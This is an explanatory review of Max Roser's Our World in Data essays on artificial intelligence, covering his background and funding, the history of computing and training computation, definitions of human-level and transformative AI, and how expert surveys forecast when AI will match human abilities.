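# Max Roser's essays on artificial intelligence: its history, expert forecasts and what is at stake

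## Who is Max Roser, and why did he turn to AI?

Max Roser (born 1983) is a German economist and the founder of Our World in Data, a free online publication of data and research on large global problems such as poverty, disease, war and climate change. Between late 2022 and early 2023 he published a series of essays on artificial intelligence for general readers. He argued that AI was advancing fast, that many experts thought machines might match human abilities within decades, and that the public should have a say in how companies build such machines. Roser studies how living standards change over the long run, and the essays use the methods of that field: long time series, charts, and summaries of other people's research.

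Roser studied geoscience, philosophy and economics, and completed his doctorate at the University of Innsbruck in Austria in 2011. In his history of Our World in Data (2019), he recalls growing up believing that all the world's big problems were getting worse, and being angry when he learned that many were not. Researchers had the evidence, but most of it was behind paywalls or in databases that few people opened. In 2011, while working in Brazil, he began collecting data for a book that would present this evidence.

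Early in 2012 he moved to Oxford to work with Tony Atkinson, an economist who had spent decades studying inequality and poverty. A typo in a table of Atkinson's own book on earnings helped turn Roser's planned book into a website. The mistake bothered Atkinson enough that he said he should have published online, where an author can fix errors. Roser built the first versions of the site on nights and weekends and supported himself by guiding bicycle tours around Europe. He opened it to the public in May 2014. The first grant, £75,883 from the Nuffield Foundation in London, ran out at the end of 2015, and 139 readers then gave $26,086 to keep the project going.

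Roser is now a professor of practice at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. He also co-directs Global Change Data Lab, the charity that owns and publishes Our World in Data. Researchers at the university contribute the site's scientific content.

### Readers and funders

The AI essays reached a large audience. Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2023) reports nearly 100 million page views for the site in 2022 and lists AI among the many topics the team covered that year. Page views fell to nearly 55 million in 2023, according to the 2024 report, and were more than 60 million in 2025. Many more people see the charts elsewhere. Those on Wikipedia pages drew over 600 million views in 2025.

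Foundations and readers pay for the work. Global Change Data Lab's *Trustees' Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2026) reports total income of £4.55 million for 2025. The Gates Foundation gave £1.47 million, mainly for work on health and development, and the Wellcome Trust gave £470,000 for work on mental health, infectious disease and the effects of climate change. Gifts from 886 individual users came to about £278,000. Another £2.2 million, nearly half the total, came from unrestricted grants and donations whose donors the trustees do not name.

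None of the restricted grants in the accounts for 2022 to 2025 was for work on AI. One donor, Google's charitable arm Google.org, did have a stake in the technology, but it paid for tools that track the United Nations' development goals.

Our World in Data has also received some money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many people in the movement rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund's *November 2019* (2019) lists a $30,000 grant to Our World in Data. Longview, a grant-maker that has had the effective altruist philosopher William MacAskill as an adviser, gave an unrestricted grant in 2020.

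In July 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered Roser's organisation a much larger sum, $7.5 million. The money was for tracking living standards, the effects of Covid-19 and other trends that bear on humanity's long-term prospects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Seen in All Corners of Empire* (2022). After FTX collapsed that November, Roser told Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, that the trustees had turned the offer down after due diligence and that his organisation had received nothing.

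These links invite suspicion, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked the team *To what degree is the content on OWID decided by OWID* and how far donors influence it. Edouard Mathieu, a colleague of Roser's, answered that the team plans and writes everything itself and that funders never review the work. He added that Longview's grant had gone into product development, about two years before the site published an article on longtermism. He did concede a looser connection, saying that Longview gave the money because it saw that the team cared about humanity's long-term flourishing, and that the team introduced its readers to longtermism for the same reason.

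He is an insider, and his account can't be fully checked because some donors are unnamed. Still, nothing in the restricted grants suggests that anyone paid for the AI essays, and a shared outlook explains the choice of subject well enough.

### From longtermism to AI

Roser wrote the longtermism article himself, in March 2022. Longtermism is the view that improving the prospects of future generations, including very distant ones, is among the most important moral tasks of the present. His essay compared the number of people who have lived so far with the far larger number who could still be born if humanity survives, and concluded that people alive today should take great care not to end that future. Anyone who accepts this and thinks AI might end that future has a clear reason to take an interest in the technology. By December 2022 Roser was writing that success or failure in controlling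 powerful AI could decide whether humanity flourishes or is destroyed.

Four essays carry the argument about AI:

- *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (December 2022) asks how AI reached its present abilities and how quickly. Its central chart shows the growth of training computation, the number of calculations that go into making a model.
- *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (December 15, 2022) asks why people find it hard to take the prospect of such a transformation seriously, how they might picture it, and what is at stake.
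- *AI timelines* asks when experts expect AI to match human abilities. Our World in Data now dates it February 7, 2023, but Roser wrote the text in November 2022 and another outlet republished it that December, so its evidence is older than its date suggests.
- *Technology over the long run* (February 22, 2023) asks how much technology can change the world within one lifetime.

Roser adjusted the grammar and layout of the second and fourth essays in October 2024. Their views remain those of 2022 and 2023.

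### The spiral and the step to AI

*Technology over the long run*, the last of the essays, gives the most direct account of why an economic historian would single out AI. Roser starts from the idea that people underestimate how different the future could be. For most of human history, the tools people knew as children were still the central ones when they grew old. Recent generations have grown used to technologies that nobody imagined when they were young.

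He makes the point with a large drawing of the history of technology. It starts at the centre of a spiral with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, and each turn covers 200,000 years. Human ancestors control fire only after twelve turns, or 2.4 million years. The last 12,000 years would fill just 6 percent of a turn, so Roser unrolls the spiral there into a straight line to make room for agriculture, writing and the wheel, which are still several thousand years apart. He stretches the line again from 1800 because inventions become so frequent. The Wright brothers flew for less than a minute in 1903, and astronauts landed on the moon 66 years later, which is about one three-thousandth of a turn on the spiral. Many people lived to see both events.

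The chart's two changes of scale understate Roser's point instead of exaggerating it. In an appendix, he draws the same history on an even scale, and almost the whole line is empty, with nearly every invention crowded into the right-hand end.

This history leads Roser to AI because intelligence, he writes, "is the main driver of innovation itself." If machines can supply intelligence too, they can help to produce new technology, and change that now takes decades might take a year or less. An endnote links the idea to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, who uses the name PASTA for a process that would automate scientific and technological progress. As of 2023, Roser saw early signs of this in two systems from the company DeepMind. AlphaFold had helped with a major problem in biology, and another system had found new algorithms of a kind useful for building AI. The second matters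 more for the argument because machines that help to improve machines could make the process self-reinforcing.

The timeline is limited evidence for this, because Roser picked the inventions himself without a stated rule for what counts as one. The telegraph, the telephone, the radio and the smartphone each get an entry, but another compiler might have grouped them under one heading or split the slow refinement of stone tools into dozens. The list also favours recent inventions, because more evidence of them survives. The telephone left patents and photographs behind, while most things that people made of wood or fibre in the Stone Age have rotted away.

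The early dates also depend on the evidence found so far, and new finds can push them back, as Roser acknowledges in his endnotes. The date for stone tools rests on cut marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia. The date for fire rests on burned bone and plant ash in a South African cave, which the excavators call only the earliest secure evidence. A different selection of entries would change the curve but would hardly remove the acceleration, because under any plausible selection the early intervals last hundreds of thousands of years and the recent ones last decades.

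A list of past inventions cannot show whether the acceleration will continue. Single technologies often advance quickly and then level off, and flight, Roser's own example, did so. Someone who extrapolated from the progress made between 1903 and 1969 would have expected lunar cities by now, but the Apollo landings ended in 1972, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner that began carrying passengers in 1976, stopped flying in 2003 without a successor. Technology as a whole has kept advancing because new fields opened as old ones slowed, but the timeline does not guarantee that this will continue.

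Another difficulty with the claim about intelligence is that people 12,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, yet the pace of invention has risen enormously since then. Most of that rise must come from something other than individual intelligence, probably larger populations, writing, trade, schooling and the stock of earlier inventions. This weakens Roser's wording more than his conclusion. If invention depends on the total amount of thinking a society can put into a problem, machines that can be copied by the thousand would add to it much as a growing population does.

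A harder limit is the time needed to test ideas and put them to use. New medicines need trials in patients, power stations take years to build, and people take time to adopt what others have invented. Coming up with ideas faster would shorten some of these delays but barely affect others. That makes Roser's "just a year" the least secure part of the argument, at least if it refers to change in how people live and not only to discoveries. He says only that this might happen if AI comes to drive innovation.

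### Human-level AI and transformative AI

In *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, Roser offers two concepts for describing future AI, one based on what an AI can do and the other on its effect on the world.

Human-level AI is a machine, or a group of machines, that can carry out the same range of intellectual tasks as humans. It could do the work of a translator, an accountant, a teacher or a therapist, as well as scientific research. Roser notes that specialists define it differently. Many require it to do 90 or 99 percent of the economically relevant tasks that people do, while a less demanding definition covers only the work that a person could do remotely at a computer. The surveys of AI researchers use even more exact definitions.

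Roser thinks the concept's strength is its familiarity, since everyone knows roughly what a person can do. But he thinks this familiarity also misleads, because computers store and process information on a scale no brain can match and fail in ways no person would. His example is an AI-generated photograph of a horse that was made in seconds and looks convincing at first glance, but the horse appears to have five legs.

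Because machines improve at different tasks at different rates, he expects the first "human-level" system to be superhuman in many respects. Machines matched the best chess players in the late 1990s and then surpassed them, and they later did the same in Go and complex strategy games. By the time a system can match people at the last and hardest task, it will have overtaken them at many others, some long before, so "human-level" will describe its weakest skills. The reasoning also holds under the looser definitions, since a system that does 90 percent of human tasks may do many of them far better than any human.

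The term "transformative AI" avoids the comparison. Roser takes it from Karnofsky, who means AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." The precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which each grew out of a general-purpose technology, one that changes how people produce a wide range of goods. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, quantifies the idea as software that raises the growth of the world economy to between 20 and 30 percent a year. At 20 percent, the economy doubles in just under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent, which is nearer to the usual pace.

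Roser sees a drawback in the concept, which is hard to picture because it specifies no abilities. It is also hard to test for, because nobody can confirm a new industrial revolution until it is under way, whereas researchers can test whether a system translates or writes software as well as a person.

Roser holds that human-level AI would certainly be transformative, because a machine that could do most people's work would change millions of lives. "Certainly" is a little strong, since a machine that could do every job might change little at first if it cost more to run than the people it replaced. Roser also holds that AI could transform the world without reaching human level, because the skills that matter most for the economy or for science need not be the ones that are hardest for machines. A system that made years of progress in chemistry or engineering every month would be transformative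 even if it still couldn't draw a horse correctly. He thinks it plausible that transformative AI will come before human-level AI, and that there may never be a machine for which human intelligence is a useful measure.

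## What does the growth of computing say about where AI is going?

Roser expects AI to become much more capable, mainly because of how it has developed so far. In *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), he traces computers and AI over eight decades and shows that the computation behind AI systems has grown exponentially. He uses that growth as a guide to the future.

Roser's history of AI starts with Theseus, a remote-controlled mouse that the American mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950. It could find its way out of a labyrinth and remember the route. Roser illustrates recent progress with images and text. The first of his nine images is a pixelated black-and-white face from 2014. Three years later, AI systems could produce images that were hard to tell from photographs. By 2022, a user could ask for a Pomeranian on a king's throne next to two tiger soldiers and get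 a photorealistic picture within seconds. His language example is PaLM, a model Google presented in April 2022, which explained six jokes, including an anti-joke meant to confuse the listener.

Examples like these come from the developers' own papers, so they probably show the systems at their best. Epoch AI, a nonprofit AI research institute, later provided better evidence by testing how often US adults can tell that a picture is AI-generated. According to its *Data Insights* (2026), they could tell about 71 percent of the time with early models from the company Midjourney, but only 54 percent of the time with models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. The average AI-generated picture in 2022 was therefore probably less convincing than Roser's selection suggests, but he was right that the pictures were becoming more convincing.

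### The benchmark chart

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to many AI systems so that they can compare the results. Roser's benchmark chart covers about two decades and fields from handwriting recognition to language understanding. Each test has its own scoring system, so the chart sets the first AI system's score in each field to −100 and the score of the people who took the same test to 0. A linear rescaling does this:

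rescaled score = 100 × (model's score − human score) ÷ (human score − first system's score)

Suppose the first system scored 40 points, people scored 90 and a newer model scores 80. The first system was 50 points behind people and the newer model is 10 behind, which is a fifth of the original gap, so the newer model is at −20. Any model above zero has outscored people.

The result depends heavily on the first system's score. If that had been 70 instead of 40, the same model with 80 points would be at −50. The top of the scale is also arbitrary. If the test has a maximum of 100 points, no model in the original example can rise above +20, however good it is. The chart can show that machines overtook people on a test, but it is a poor guide to how far ahead they are.

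By 2022 AI systems had passed the human score in every field on the chart. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach human level, while systems in newer fields overtook people within a few years. Roser cautions that the apparent speed depends partly on when researchers began testing. Progress in language understanding would look much slower if they had started testing it much earlier.

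He also warns that test results overstate what the systems can do outside the tests, where they may fail in surprising ways. In 2022, they were still much worse than people in some real uses, while speech and image recognition were already cheap enough to be available on ordinary phones.

### The training computation chart

In the essay's main chart, each circle stands for one AI system, with its date on the horizontal axis and its training computation on the vertical axis. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. A petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOPs. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with each grid line marking 100 times as much computation as the one below, so a quantity that doubles at a steady rate forms a straight line.

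For the first six decades, training computation doubled roughly every 20 months, or grew about 50 percent a year. Roser notes that this matches Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. From about 2010, the doubling time fell to around six months, which is fourfold growth every year.

Roser's own figures can be used to check the doubling time. AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012, took 470 petaFLOP to train, more than any system before it. Ten years later, PaLM took about 2.5 billion petaFLOP, or 5.3 million times as much. Training computation therefore doubled a little more than 22 times in 120 months, or once every five to six months. An endnote also gives PaLM's figure as 2.7 billion petaFLOP, which would shorten the doubling time by only about a day.

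Two record holders can't establish a trend by themselves, but the wider data show a similar rate of growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth for the most notable models at 4.1 times a year since 2010, a doubling time of just under six months. However, researchers at Epoch AI contributed to both sets of figures, so the agreement doesn't rule out an error in the underlying estimates.

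### From more computation to more ability

Roser concludes that AI systems became more powerful as training computation increased. The chart's vertical axis measures only the computation, so readers have to judge the systems' power from what they know about them.

There is good reason to think that the growth of computing and AI's growing abilities are connected. Roser notes that larger neural networks with more data and computation have gained abilities that surprised researchers. But he also names algorithms and data as fundamental drivers of ability, and both improved over the same years. In an endnote he adds that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling exponentially, which shows that methods improved too. The chart cannot separate the effects of computation, algorithms and data. The same difficulty affects a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, cited by Roser,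 that extends the computation trend to the point where it might match the human brain.

In March 2023, Roser also argued in *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development* that since the field had come this far with few resources, it should keep advancing now that it has much more money and many more people. Corporate investment in AI in 2021 was about 30 times as large as eight years earlier, after adjusting for US inflation. The number of research publications had doubled in about a decade, and conferences had become much larger.

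This assumes that the same money and effort will keep producing about as much progress as before. Researchers often solve the easier problems first, after which a larger budget may only maintain the previous pace. Investment also grew far more slowly than computation. It rose 30-fold in eight years, doubling about every 20 months, whereas computation that doubles every six months grows about 65,000-fold in that time. Cheaper computation and a larger share of spending on the largest models probably explain much of the difference, and that share can only rise so far.

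Roser was right, at least, that the resources would be available. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on computation and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Missing figures

Roser and his colleagues Edouard Mathieu, Charlie Giattino and Veronika Samborska have continued the data work in Our World in Data's topic page *Artificial Intelligence*, which collects the site's charts and articles on the subject. The page's stated purpose is to involve more of society in decisions that currently rest with "a small group of entrepreneurs and engineers." The interactive version of the computation chart uses data from Epoch AI, whose database covers more than 3,200 systems since 1950.

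That chart has become less informative about the newest models. To fix this, Roser's colleagues Hannah Ritchie, Esteban Ortiz-Ospina and Daniel Bachler called for a law or rule requiring companies to publish how much computation they use to train their models, in *AI leaders say they want transparency* (December 7, 2026). Most points on the chart are outside estimates by Epoch AI, and these can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Thirty is almost five doublings, so at a six-month doubling time such an error equals about two and a half years of growth. This makes little difference to a trend that spans more than twenty powers of ten, but it could easily hide a slowdown or a surge in the last two years.

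Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half the models are missing from the chart because researchers can't make even a rough estimate. Most of the missing models are frontier models, the most advanced of their time, and almost none of the leading models from the past year has an estimate.

Ritchie adds that the companies could publish the numbers within a day, because they already need them for regulators. One of her readers, Kevin Lacker, objected that companies count FLOP in different ways and that a calculation on an old chip is not equivalent to one on a new chip. A shared definition would resolve much of this problem. Even inconsistent reports would probably be closer to the truth than estimates that can be wrong by a factor of 30.

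### Roser's 2022 statements in 2026

In December 2022 Roser saw "no signs" that the trends were about to hit limits. But he wrote in his endnotes that the growth of training computation would at some point slow to the pace of Moore's law, and that researchers at Epoch AI thought this would most likely happen in the early 2030s.

The growth per model continued for several years. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 200 times as much as PaLM, which means that computation doubled about every five months between the two models. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the record in the second half of 2026, but this is weak evidence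 of a slowdown, because outsiders have few estimates for later models.

Data on chips are more complete. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Companies use these chips both to train many models and to run them for customers, so slower growth in sales does not show that the largest training runs grew more slowly. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

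Over a longer period, however, the supply of chips limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of that capacity must grow about 1.5-fold a year, unless companies train for longer or use the chips more efficiently.

There is still room for this, because most AI computation probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI has found. Once that room is gone, companies would have to build new capacity faster, and their capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Training also competes with customers for chips. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Roser's statement that no limits were in sight held up for the next few years,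 but it would no longer be accurate in 2026.

Roser's remark that AI systems were "not yet able to produce long, coherent texts" is out of date. Models now write long reports and computer programs, and they contribute to research papers. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before journal publication) acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. Many of those uses may have been minor, but 6 percent of the preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution. Roser had also wondered whether people would one day read a bestselling novel by an AI, which depends partly on what readers want to buy.

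### Computation or better methods?

How long AI can keep improving quickly depends on what drives the progress. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler distinguish computation from what they call know-how, better ways to design and train models. More computation requires chips, which come from a small number of factories. It also requires power plants and grid connections, which take years to build and which governments or local communities can block. Know-how faces none of these obstacles. If it is the main source of progress, AI could keep improving very quickly and leave governments little time to react.

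They compare this to the Industrial Revolution. If growth had come only from more people working longer hours, it would soon have reached a limit, but better machines and methods let each worker produce far more.

In January 2025 their own site was more certain. Its summary of an article on the topic page said that recent AI owed more to building larger systems than to scientific breakthroughs. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives this some support. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared their scores on fairly easy tests. The newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold. Over the same six years, growth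 of 4.1 times a year would have increased training computation nearly 5,000-fold.

On these numbers computation contributed more, but the comparison is rough. The largest models in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, about 50 million times less than Grok 4, and Patel and Han could not test the companies' private methods. They also think new designs mattered most because they made very large training runs possible. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate a related problem. A new method might make a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but one with 100,000 times as much computation four times as efficient. Most of the benefit then comes from combining the method with more computation, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

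Newer evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that was not in its training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next word or word fragment. A lower loss means better predictions.

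*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 percent a year at the old rate, and rises by about 17 percent a year at the new one.

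It is too early to call this a lasting change of pace. A pseudonymous forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into practice at once. If so, the jump is at least partly a one-time catch-up. The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

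The slow years before 2026 matter just as much for Roser's argument. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining loss, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not capture this stage.

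Epoch AI likewise found that capabilities began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared, although one of its measures, based on a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such change. Reasoning models also use more computation to answer each question, which a chart of training computation doesn't include.

AI therefore kept improving, as Roser expected, during years when OpenAI's pretraining barely improved. This supports his forecast but makes training computation a less complete explanation for it. We can't tell from the new loss figures how much came from computation and how much from better methods, because OpenAI did not publish the computation behind each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the fall in loss since February 2026 came from larger training runs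 or from getting more out of each calculation.

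## When did experts expect human-level AI, and how have their forecasts changed?

In Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023), Roser collected researchers' and forecasters' predictions of when human-level AI would be developed, because the growth of computing doesn't give a date. He wrote it just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the predictions were made before most of the public had used a chatbot.

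### Three surveys and a forecasting community

Roser's main evidence is a survey that Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, ran with colleagues in the summer of 2022. They contacted 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Of these, 738 responded and 356 gave complete answers to the question about human-level AI. That is only 8 percent of the people contacted, partly because most questions went to only some of the respondents to keep the survey short, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

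The question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. Half the experts named a date before 2061 for when the chance of HLMI would reach 50 percent, and 90 percent named a date within 100 years. A few thought it would never come.

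Roser added two older surveys that defined human-level AI differently. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 99 percent of paid human tasks at least as well as a typical person. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one. Across the three surveys, more than half the experts thought there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI before some point in the 2060s.

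Each date is the year by which experts gave human-level AI a certain chance of arriving, not the year they predicted it would arrive. In the 2019 survey, the average expert put that chance at 10 percent by 2035, 50 percent by 2060 and 90 percent by 2105. Roser wrote that he would like researchers to focus on higher thresholds too, such as 80 percent.

Roser also included a forecast from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events and see how well they did. The question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a different kind of machine. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, the machine must be a single software system and, among other conditions, reliably pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who try to expose it. In November 2022 the Metaculus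 community gave an even chance that such a system would be devised by 2040. Roser writes that the forecast moved about a decade closer that spring, but his endnote has it falling from 2058 in March to 2040 in July, which is 18 years.

Roser trusts the forecasters because research shows that groups that get good feedback can be surprisingly accurate. But forecasters can only get feedback on questions that have already been resolved, and a good record on those is weaker evidence that they can predict events decades away.

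### Cotra's calculation

The last forecast in the essay comes from Ajeya Cotra, who published it in 2020 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked when transformative AI would become possible and affordable. Her example was a "virtual professional", a program that could do roughly everything an educated person can do remotely at a computer, a hundred times as fast and at no greater cost.

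Her method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs each second.
2. Combine this with hypotheses about how much training a machine would need to become that capable, using the methods of 2020. One of them, the "lifetime anchor", sets the requirement at all the computation a brain performs up to about age 32.
3. Extrapolate past trends to find when someone could afford that much computation.

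Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds. If we assume for illustration that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, the lifetime anchor is 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM had already used about 2.5 times as much by 2022, and it was nothing like a virtual professional. Either the brain performs far more computation than assumed here, or machines need more training than a person gets in a lifetime, or the amount of computation is a poor guide to ability. Cotra therefore considered several hypotheses, some of which require vastly more training.

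Because growth is exponential, errors in the estimate shift the forecast date less than one might expect. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than the estimate, the date is ten doublings later. Those take five years at a six-month doubling time, but almost 17 years at the 20-month pace of earlier decades. Cotra herself called the idea of measuring the brain's computation "conceptually fraught and empirically murky."

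Her central estimate was a 50 percent chance by 2050. In the most aggressive scenario she found plausible, that date was 2040, and in the most conservative it was 2090. Two years later she moved her central estimate to 2040.

Other models gave much later dates. Grace and colleagues cite a review in which the median for Cotra's type of model was 2052, while a model based on "semi-informative priors" gave a date after 2100 and another gave one after 3000. Roser mentions the semi-informative priors report in his appendix but leaves it off his chart, so the only model shown there is among those with earlier dates.

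### What the 1,128 people were forecasting

Roser writes that his chart shows the forecasts of 1,128 people: 812 experts from the surveys, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. The sum is correct, but it combines forecasts that are not comparable. The 315 forecasters contribute one combined date, Cotra's date is the output of a model, and the 812 experts answered three different questions in three different years. Some experts may also be counted twice, because Zhang and Grace recruited from the same two conferences.

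The sources are not fully independent either, because Open Philanthropy also helped fund Grace's survey. Roser cautions that the definitions "differ very much" and describes each in an appendix, but the total still makes the evidence look larger and more uniform than it is.

### How the wording changes the date

A framing effect is a difference in answers that comes from wording logically equivalent questions differently. Grace and colleagues tested for one by splitting their respondents into two groups. They asked one group how many years until the chance of HLMI reached 10, 50 and 90 percent, and the other how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years.

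In Grace's 2016 survey, the forecast depended on how the question was asked. People asked to name the year when there would be an even chance of human-level AI gave 2054, while the answers of people asked for probabilities implied 2068. The two formats should agree, since someone who expects an even chance in 30 years should give less than 50 percent for 20 years and more than 50 percent for 40. Roser's team read both years off a chart, so they are approximate.

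Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much larger difference. In the same survey, the average forecast was 2061 for machines that can do every task and 2138 for machines that can do every occupation. The later date for occupations makes little sense, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should already be able to do every job.

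| Survey | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2054 | 2068 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2050 | 2070 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2040 | 2057 | 2047 | 2116 |

All dates are for a 50 percent chance. The 2138 is Roser's figure; Grace and colleagues now give 2136.

Nobody knows why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, suggest several explanations. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then a job likely to be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them how hard some work is to automate. They may also have pictured physical labour when they read "occupation" but not "task", or estimated when society would adopt the machines,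 despite being told not to.

### Do Roser's conclusions survive his warnings?

Roser warns readers not to give the surveys too much weight, because experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its future. He cites research by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock on how poorly experts in many fields have forecast. His best-known example is Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, two years before the brothers did so themselves. In an endnote, he adds the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine."

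Both men expected too little, but AI researchers have sometimes been too optimistic. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

Roser concludes only that most AI experts take very powerful AI seriously, although they disagree widely about when it will come. Every survey shows this disagreement, and framing effects add to it. The surveys also support the first part of his conclusion. Even the question about all occupations, which drew the most sceptical answers in the 2023 survey, produced an average forecast of a 10 percent chance by 2037. The 2022 survey is stronger evidence that the view is widespread, because 90 percent of respondents named a date within a century for HLMI, whereas a minority of enthusiasts could in principle have produced the 2023 average.

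Researchers who find the subject silly may have ignored the invitation. In 2023 Grace and colleagues described the survey only vaguely in the invitation, which probably limited this problem. Just 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the survey. But the same figure undermines another of Roser's phrases, "the majority of those who study this question," because most respondents study AI but few had studied this question in particular.

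Roser's more ambitious statements depend on how the survey questions were worded. He writes that most experts see an even chance of transformative AI within 50 years, or by about 2072. Answers to the question about tasks support a date like that for HLMI, which is a different concept. Answers to the question about occupations give a date well into the next century. Roser discloses the later date in an appendix but uses the earlier ones in his charts, so the charts don't show that a change of wording can add 77 years to the forecast.

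### Forecasts since 2022

Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers, 15 percent of those they contacted. The date for an even chance of HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for automating all occupations fell from 2164 to 2116. The team had added researchers from four more publication venues, but those from the original two conferences gave very similar answers, so the new sample does not explain the change. The journal version appeared in October 2025, two years after the survey.

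Forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys hardly changed. On average they moved one year earlier, and 11 moved later. Perhaps ChatGPT changed how researchers felt about AI in general more than their view of any particular skill.

Some of these task forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Three years later, in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The respondents had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do mathematics of this kind.

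A miss of 24 years is a serious reason to doubt the survey, but it doesn't mean every date in it is too late. Respondents expected AI to need 17 years before it could install the wiring in a new house, and progress in mathematics is little evidence that it will happen sooner. Researchers have also predicted dates that were too early. By 2023, the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had moved later.

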